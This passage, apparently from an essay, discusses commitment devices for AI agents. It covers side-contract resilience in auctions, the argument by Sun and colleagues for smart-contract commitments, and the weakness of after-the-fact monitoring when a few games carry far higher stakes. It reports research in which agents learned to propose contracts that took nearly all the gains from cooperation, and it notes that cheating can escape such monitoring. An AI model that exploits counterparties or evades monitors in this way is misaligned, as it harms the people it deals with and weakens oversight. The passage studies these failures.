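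Landis and Schwartzbach assume that the buyers know each other's values and can make commitments that depend on other commitments. The result is theoretical, but attested agents would come close to being able to make such commitments. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) gives another example, in which one vendor deploys a contract and everyone else's best response is to comply.

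A game is *side contract resilient* if its equilibrium stays the same when players can deploy side contracts. Designers can check this efficiently for two-player games in which both players see every move. No efficient method is known for games in general, so designers may be unable to rule out an attack before they launch a large auction.

### The case for commitment devices

Sun and colleagues acknowledge many of these dangers but still want more research on commitment devices for AI agents. They argue that laws and regulators are too slow to coordinate software that deals with unfamiliar parties and acts immediately. A central mediator could act faster, but it could take bribes or favor itself. For example, an auctioneer who sees every bid can add a fake one to raise the winner's price. Cryptographic commitments can prevent some of this cheating, and smart contracts let agents make binding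 agreements without relying on one company.

Sun and colleagues also see blockchains as a place to test how agents cooperate when real money is at stake, since blockchain systems already face opponents who could gain millions or billions of dollars. The researchers work for blockchain organizations, including Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But they also cite failures, such as research in which agents learned to propose contracts that gave one agent nearly all the gains from cooperation.

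Systems that monitor agents and punish cheating afterward work poorly when a few games have far higher stakes than the rest, because the usual penalty is too small for those games. In one case, someone exploited such unequal payoffs and caused a loss of $20 million.
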